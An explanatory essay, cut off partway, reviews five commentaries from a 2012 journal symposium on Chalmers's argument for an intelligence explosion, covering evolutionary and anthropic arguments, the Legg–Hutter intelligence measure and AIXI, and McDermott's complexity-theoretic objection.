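# Five commentaries on whether an intelligence explosion is feasible, from Uziel Awret's 2012 singularity symposium

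## What was the symposium, and what argument were its authors answering?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond human levels, in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Many people now call it "the singularity", a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. For decades most of the discussion took place outside universities, in popular books, on internet forums and at workshops. David Chalmers, a philosopher who works mainly on consciousness, tried to change that with *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He laid the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

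His article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which ran a symposium on it in 2012. Five of the commentaries bear most directly on whether an intelligence explosion could happen and how fast. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote one with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Three AI researchers, Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott and Jürgen Schmidhuber, wrote one each, and Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, wrote the fifth.

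### How the symposium came about

Chalmers had been interested in the idea since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He gave a talk on it at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and then a plenary lecture at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Uziel Awret, who taught physics at a university in Washington, D.C., writes in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers discussed the lecture at a party at the end of the conference and agreed that it would suit a special issue. Awret became the guest editor and sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, cognitive scientists, biologists, futurists and science fiction writers. He received enough for two double issues, numbers 1–2 and 7–8 of volume 19.

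The symposium had 26 contributions. Chalmers (2012) replied to them in the second issue, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the authors. The rest included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and a psychiatrist. Awret and Chalmers (2016) collected the article and the commentaries in a book, *The Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us*.

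Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) ran in the second issue, on pages 103 to 130. Awret's introduction wrongly places it in the first issue, where the contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic, does not include it.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would design better machines than any human could. Those machines would design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

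Chalmers fills in a step that Good left implicit. If a machine is more intelligent than people, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing speed that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the endless series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to only four years. Physical limits would end the series early, though Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere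 near them. For his argument, he doesn't count a machine as more intelligent just because it is faster, and either explosion could happen without the other. He uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

The argument itself needs three grades of machine. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline, the premises are:

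1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

The premises imply that there will be AI++ within centuries. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", which the argument needs.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational: people or machines may not want to build a successor, or may prevent others from building one. Chalmers limits the term because his conclusion would be close to trivial if it covered everything that might prevent an explosion. For instance, if nobody is able to build a more intelligent machine, he counts that as a false premise rather than a defeater.

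Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, but he did not expect a ban to hold indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

The time limits are deliberately loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His argument does not depend on this judgement about the AI of 2010, so someone who thought him far too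 cautious about dates could still accept all three premises.

### Why there would be AI at all

One of the two arguments for the first premise is that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers takes the brain to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. The emulation would count as AI because Chalmers stipulates that behaviour alone is the measure of intelligence here, so it doesn't matter whether the emulation is conscious or really understands anything.

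In his reply Chalmers gave rough dates for this. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science, but they show how slowly the work could go and still be finished "within centuries".

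The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers saw that an opponent could reply that evolution had needed an enormously complicated history or enormous luck, but he still thought the argument made a prima facie case.

### From AI to AI+

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, AI+ follows almost by definition, since someone only has to improve the method a little. The premise's substantive claim is that the first AI will come from an extendible method.

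Some methods of producing intelligence can't easily be improved to produce more of it. Biological reproduction, for example, regularly produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Chalmers considers direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution (breeding programs through variation and selection) more promising, because nearly every program has turned out to be improvable, and engineers can usually refine a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

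Much of Chalmers's case for the first premise rests on brain emulation, yet he concedes that emulation is not obviously extendible, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a less faithful one. He answers that emulations would help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and learn from them how thinking works. That is plausible, but someone who reaches AI by emulation would still have to discover such a method before reaching AI+.

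### From AI+ to AI++

The third premise is Good's argument again, and it is the one Chalmers states most precisely. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is its creator, which may be a human. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. Chalmers defines each later system, AIₙ₊₁, as one that AIₙ created and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ.

The minimum step matters because improvements can continue forever while their total stays below a fixed level. Gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 1, whereas gains that never fall below δ eventually pass any fixed level. The definition specifies what would count as AI₂ or AI₃ but leaves open whether AI₁ can build such a machine.

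For that Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis. As Chalmers put it in 2012, the thesis is that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in a designer's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of what it can design. The series then builds itself step by step:

- AI₀ was able to build AI₁, so the best system within AI₀'s reach is at least as intelligent as AI₁.
- AI₁ exceeds AI₀ by δ, so by the thesis the best system within its own reach exceeds the best within AI₀'s reach by δ.
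- AI₁ can therefore build a system that exceeds AI₁ itself by at least δ. That system is AI₂, and the same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃.

The number of steps to AI++ depends on how intelligence is measured. An argument that works on one measure may fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure, so Chalmers asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as the one before, the series passes 100 times human intelligence at the 49th generation. The thesis therefore only has to hold for a few dozen generations of one type of system.

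None of this determines how long a generation lasts. The "within decades" in the third premise depends on the further assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggested that denying it was perhaps an opponent's most promising move. To support it, he wrote that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example shows that a small advantage in a designer can make a large difference to the product. It is weaker support for the thesis, which concerns designers whose products are better designers than they are, because Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

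Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He argued that it needs only some capacity G, such as programming ability, for which a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode, and so will any other capacity H that rises when G rises far enough. The question for these readers is then whether G correlates with other important capacities, because an explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it brought no gain in science or strategy.

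### Where the contributors stood

In his reply, Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to the claim that a singularity is likely. About four endorsed it, another eleven or so leaned towards it or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were wholly sceptical. Those figures add up to 25 because they leave out Richard Brown's article, which is about consciousness. The tally is one reader's impression of a group that an editor had largely invited, so it doesn't show what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed in 2012.

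The five commentaries fall on both sides of the debate. Chalmers counted Hutter and Schmidhuber among the four commentators who endorsed a singularity, Shulman and Bostrom among the sympathetic, and McDermott and Heylighen among the outright sceptics. He also mildly complained that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

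Shulman and Bostrom address only the evolutionary argument for the first premise. They ask how much we can infer from human existence about how hard it is to produce intelligence, given that intelligence must already have arisen on any planet where someone can ask the question.

McDermott criticizes the later part of the argument, but Awret and Chalmers identify different steps as his target. Awret presents him as a critic of extendible methods, and therefore of the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers takes him to be attacking the step from AI+ to AI++, which does not rely on extendible methods, and much of their disagreement results from this.

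Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, accepts nearly everything in Chalmers's article but examines intelligence, a concept the article leaves undefined. He asks what intelligence is, whether it has an upper bound, and whether anyone, inside or outside the process, could tell an explosion of intelligence from one of mere speed. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time, and uses "intelligence explosion" for what Chalmers calls a singularity.

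Heylighen also writes about what intelligence is, but as a sceptic. He thinks a mind can't be separated from its body and surroundings, and Awret reads this as a rejection of the emulation argument.

In *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*, Schmidhuber (2012) disputes none of the premises. He wants the debate to move from well-worn topics to recent technical results, especially his own Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Chalmers had mentioned Gödel machines in a 2010 footnote as a theoretical example of systems that could start improving themselves from below the human level. He noted that nobody had yet implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large.

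## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that engineers can build it?

Evolution produced human intelligence once, on one planet, and Chalmers infers from this that engineers can produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same inference since the 1970s. He compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom identify two different arguments in this inference and state the premises of each.

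### Two arguments from evolution

They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it does not take extraordinary luck.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

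This leaves the engineers' method open. The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but specifies a method, which is to breed intelligent programs. It assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the relevant work that natural selection did among our ancestors.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1, grant premise 4 and leave premise 3 undefended. Premise 3 depends on optimism about engineers, which has to be supported by evidence from outside evolutionary history. Too much optimism would also make the argument pointless, because someone who is sure that engineers will find clever tricks would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and wouldn't need evolution as evidence. Most of the paper is therefore about premise 2, which both arguments share.

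### How much computing would a replay take?

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also needs an estimate of the computation required. Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, for example, so there is no need to re-evolve cell metabolism. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Testing the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a candidate brain means running it, so they base their estimate on the number of neurons.

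About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

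To replay a billion years in one year, a computer has to run these neurons a billion times faster than life. Every second it must simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neuron-seconds of activity. The rest depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs:

| Type of model | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
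| Extremely simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which are electrically realistic | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure is right, but the lower one seems to be a slip, because it would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. Even the least demanding models the paper lists need about one per second for each neuron, which makes the minimum about 10³⁴.

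The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, supercomputers would become 10¹⁵ times as powerful in a century and reach 10³¹ operations per second, almost the printed minimum. Reaching the corrected minimum would take about 120 years, and reaching the maximum almost 190.

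Engineers could surely improve on an exact rerun of evolution. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and selection often works against intelligence because large brains use energy and mature slowly. The paper's authors can't say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, since they think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. If a realistic world were necessary, the computation required could become infeasible. Robots in the real world wouldn't need a simulated one, but they would have to live and compete in real time, possibly for millions of years.

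Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough. Their estimate also assumes that evolution needed only one planet to produce intelligence. If evolution failed on many planets and succeeded on one by luck, engineers would have to simulate the failures too.

### Why our existence is weak evidence

Evolution's success on Earth does not establish premise 2, because of an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only observe from places that produced them. The paper contrasts two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", nervous systems can improve smoothly from the most primitive to the human brain, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In either scenario, if the universe is large enough to contain any observers, they will find that evolution succeeded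 on their own planet.

Most traits are not subject to this selection effect. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides on the same argument, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have existed on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar on Earth is evidence that it is not terribly hard to evolve. Suppose sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers, and both possibilities seem equally likely. Finding it on our own planet then makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure. We can't draw the same inference from finding intelligence here, or at least not so simply.

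Whether our existence is evidence at all depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. One answer, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings that evolved. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

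The two assumptions give different answers in a case called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room, and you find that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10.

- **With SSA alone**, heads and tails are equally likely before you see the number. Everyone is in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Seeing the number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.
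- **With SIA added**, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number shifts the odds by the same factor towards heads, so the two end up equally likely.

Under SSA, if the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, our existence is not evidence about how rarely evolution produces intelligence, because every member of that class comes from a planet where it succeeded. SIA strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence. There would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with beings like us under that scenario, so SIA makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Non-hard Intelligence is true.

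Our observations moderate this a little. We appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and we see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would see this, so SIA favours moderate difficulty over extreme ease. SIA still makes the probability of Hard Intelligence negligible.

Many people distrust SIA because it yields strong conclusions from almost no data. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny prior probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes". Without SIA, we have to judge premise 2 on facts about evolution that our existence doesn't guarantee.

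### Octopuses, crows and elephants

One such fact is that impressive intelligence evolved several times. Any intelligent species will find that its own ancestors evolved whatever its intelligence required, but other lineages need not have done so. The selection effect therefore does not undermine evidence from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a trait in separate lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, and they use tools, remember and communicate visually. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage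 split from ours about 100 million years ago, are comparable to the great apes in some respects. Getting from a simple nervous system to abilities like these can't have taken extraordinary luck, unless the luck lay in something that all these animals inherited.

Shulman and Bostrom take that exception seriously. Nervous systems appear to have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that later made large brains possible. Eyes are a precedent, since they evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the genes that control their development go back to a shared ancestor. Octopus or crow intelligence may also be of a type that does not scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.

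No other living species has crossed the remaining gap, between these animals and us. This is weak evidence that the gap is hard to cross, because humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of the dominant tool user, leaving little room for another species to follow. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, make the same point about Neanderthals, whom our ancestors may have driven to extinction. They also cite a 2019 review in which Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke compared cognition across species and found no higher human ability without precursors in other animals.

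Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to language, which some linguists consider fundamentally different from animal communication because it lets people combine expressions into larger ones without limit. If this ability required several genetic changes that were useless separately, its evolution could have been extremely improbable. Precursors in other species don't rule this out, since the ingredients could be common even if the combination is rare. Convergent evolution is therefore good evidence that crow-level intelligence is not hard to evolve once nervous systems exist, but much weaker evidence about how hard the remaining step to human intelligence is.

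### What the timing suggests

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the time at which we evolved is also evidence. Intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, which will stay habitable for perhaps another billion. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence usually takes to evolve should be close to the time Earth stays habitable, because the first depends on biology and the second on the physics of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will evolve in time on only a few planets, often late in their habitable periods, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet like Earth.

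The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there can have been. In Carter's model, a "hard step" has a constant small chance of happening each year and would, on average, take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the consequences in *The Great Filter* (1998) with an example in which you have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You will almost certainly fail, but in the rare successful attempts the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with 0.24 hours left over at the end.

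The two hardest locks take equally long in these successes, although one is ten times harder than the other, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard a step was from how long it took. The time left over also matches the time spent on each hard lock. If *n* hard steps and the leftover time divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 roughly equal parts, we can estimate *n* from the leftover. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.6 billion, or one fifth, which suggests about four hard steps.

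More steps are possible, but they would make our arrival surprisingly early. Doubling the available time doubles the small chance of completing one hard step and multiplies the chance of completing *n* steps in sequence by 2ⁿ, so the chance of finishing by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed within 5.6 billion years, the share that do so within the first 4.5 billion is therefore (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. For seven steps this is about 22%, close to the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson.

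They use this figure to argue for fewer than eight hard steps, but a one-in-five chance is hardly surprising. Under the same formula, the share doesn't fall below 5% until 14 steps. The share also depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion more years, and the upper estimate gives a share of about 9% for seven steps. The model is much better at excluding large numbers of steps. For a hundred steps, the share is about three in ten billion.

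The timing of the hard steps matters more for AI. Suppose there were seven and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. In the model, the other six are scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is below 1%. Engineers don't have to reproduce the origin of life or of multicellular bodies. If most of the luck was needed for steps like those, human-level intelligence could be very rare in the universe and still not be hard to build. Shulman also thinks this implies that human-level AI might arrive with little warning after AI reaches the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

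The model can't be used to detect one kind of bad luck. An early type of nervous system that could never support human-level intelligence might evolve quickly on most planets and prevent better types from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but its timing would look normal on the planets where it did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers could conceivably run into similar dead ends, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach.

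Later work has supported both sides. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered up to four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and estimated how long each would usually take. They first gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years, then accounted for the fossil dates and the selection effect. Given the selection effect, fossil dates can rule out very short waiting times but not very long ones. With three or four transitions, they found a probability of more than 99% that a planet like Earth has less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence.

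Much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumptions. With three transitions, the model gave 73% of the probability to such cases before it used any fossil dates. Engineers can also skip three of the four transitions. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report that the most common candidate for a very improbable step in our past is the complex cell, which no AI designer needs.

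Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They argue that humans could not have appeared much earlier because the air lacked oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history. Some steps seem to have happened only once, but other lineages may have taken them and died out, or the first to succeed may have kept out the rest. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned free-living bacteria into permanent organs of photosynthesis, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

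The paper doesn't claim to refute the hard-steps model. It suggests testing the model by looking for signs of life, including oxygen, in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, since many should have them if there were no hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen. This made short waiting times more likely, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% to cases where the chance of intelligence was below one in a trillion. The two sides disagree largely about how plausible astronomically long waiting times are to begin with, which fossils can't settle.

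### Chalmers's reply

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. SIA strongly supports premise 2, and SSA, combined with the evidence from convergence and timing, perhaps supports it moderately. Chalmers, who had little to add, was fairly sympathetic to SIA and agreed that the selection effect does not undermine the evidence from the octopus. He also thought that artificial evolution could take a quite different route from natural evolution, so engineers would not have to match the complexity of life's history. Even so, he found the doubts serious enough to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", and he relied mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise.

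Emulation does avoid the selection effect, because billions of human brains now exist to study and copy, however lucky evolution was to produce them. But relying on emulation instead of artificial evolution makes the next step of Chalmers's argument harder. Artificial evolution is probably an extendible method, and he concedes that emulation is not obviously one.

Engineers have since built capable AI by training neural networks on text and other data, without emulating a brain or replaying evolution. This is direct evidence for premise 3, which the paper left undefended, and it makes the resources a replay would require largely irrelevant to whether AI is feasible. It is much less informative about premise 2, because the networks learn from the writing of humans, whose intelligence had already evolved.

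## Is there a limit that would stop an intelligence explosion?

Engineers might build human-level AI and then find that it can't get much better, either because intelligence has a maximum or because each improvement is smaller than the one before. Hutter examines whether there is a maximum, and McDermott argues that the improvements would shrink. Hutter first distinguishes intelligence from speed, because computers could become enormously faster without anyone becoming more intelligent.

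### A faster mind in a faster world

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten doublings, the computers run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years is left. After twenty, they run about a million times as fast, with two minutes left. For the AIs running on these computers, each doubling still takes two years of work, so they experience an endless amount of time within the four years.

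Hutter imagines software minds, which he calls insiders, living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing, because their thoughts, clocks and conversations all stay in step. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, where people would seem to move more and more slowly but would not seem any less intelligent. If the extra power is used to add inhabitants instead, each of them thinks no faster than before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no reason to assume that this continues without limit.

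Outsiders could at first record what happened inside and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually their instruments would fail to keep up. Even a perfect recording might not help, because insiders have good reasons to compress their data, and fully compressed data look like random noise, since any visible pattern could be used to compress them further. Outsiders might end up measuring the heat and a few statistics of a process they no longer connected with intelligence. They would fare worse if the explosion went outward, turning more and more matter into computers, because they would have to compete with the insiders for resources.

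Chalmers expected an explosion to be easier to notice. The simulated world would probably contain some processes that had not sped up, which insiders could use for comparison. Better algorithms would also change how insiders thought, as well as how fast. Outsiders would probably feel some effects even if the explosion used a fixed amount of matter. He agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, and suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which of them counts as more intelligence.

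The boundary is especially unclear when a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't. It has more time to think about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects this limits how much the extra thinking can achieve.

### A measure with a maximum

To ask whether intelligence itself could explode, Hutter needs a definition. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had expressed this as a formula:

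Υ(π) = Σₑ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ V(π, e)

Here π is the agent and e is an environment, meaning any world or task that a computer could simulate. V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth, so simple environments count most. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments. It also lies between 0 and 1, because the weights add up to at most 1.

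Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit its observations so far, weights them by simplicity in the same way, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, but real systems could come closer and closer to its score.

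Whether a maximum level of intelligence rules out an explosion seems to depend on how hard the maximum is to reach and how intelligence is measured. Hutter gives the example of a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn and extra speed cannot produce a better player. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it means searching every line of play to the end of the game, which would take far too long. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without ever reaching the maximum. Suppose that successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on a scale where perfect play scores 1, so that the gains shrink towards zero. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score grows towards infinity as play approaches perfection.

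Hutter doubts that the new scale makes this a real explosion. He finds the original scale more natural, because an extra 0.001 makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent. But he accepts that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide which survive, much as split seconds decide a race.

Small differences near a maximum can matter more than the comparison with racing suggests. Suppose an agent's score were its chance of getting each step of a task right, and the task needed 100 correct steps in a row. An agent with a score of 0.9 would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. With 0.99 it would succeed 37% of the time, and with 0.999, 90% of the time. The example shows that agents with similar scores on a bounded scale can differ enormously in what they can do, although Υ is not a success rate of this kind.

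How far people are below the maximum also matters. Hutter doubts that we are near it, though he can't rule it out. Chalmers's conclusion requires only AI++, so a maximum above that level would end the explosion but not prevent it. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly says that a mathematical model in which growth goes to infinity can still describe most of the rise if actual growth levels off only after many orders of magnitude.

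The formula gives a maximum whichever reference machine is used, but our distance from that maximum depends on the machine. The reference machine is roughly the programming language in which programs are written, so it affects the length of the shortest program. For many purposes the choice makes little difference, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it can completely change which agents count as intelligent. With one machine they constructed, AIXI starts out convinced that any departure from a particular lazy routine will bring permanent misery, so it never tries anything else. They also showed that a suitable machine can bring any program's score close to the maximum.

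### Shrinking gains, and P versus NP

McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, pointed out that a series of improvements approaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. With gains of 10 points, 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, machines could improve forever and stay within 20 points of where they started. This objection does not require that there be a most intelligent possible agent. After a miscommunication with McDermott, the editors printed a faulty draft of his article, and he put a corrected version online.

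Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the minimum step, δ, which excludes such a series by definition. He acknowledged that an opponent could still deny that each system can build the next.

McDermott did deny it. In a separate note, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he used computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, to try to prove that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

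P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in "polynomial time", meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be slow but checking a completed one takes seconds. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

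McDermott's version of an extendible method produces a series of programs. Each must solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size from an NP-complete class, and the size increases with each step. Roughly speaking, if each step were also quick, you could solve a problem of any size by running the method until it produced a program that could handle it. This would be a fast method for an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP.

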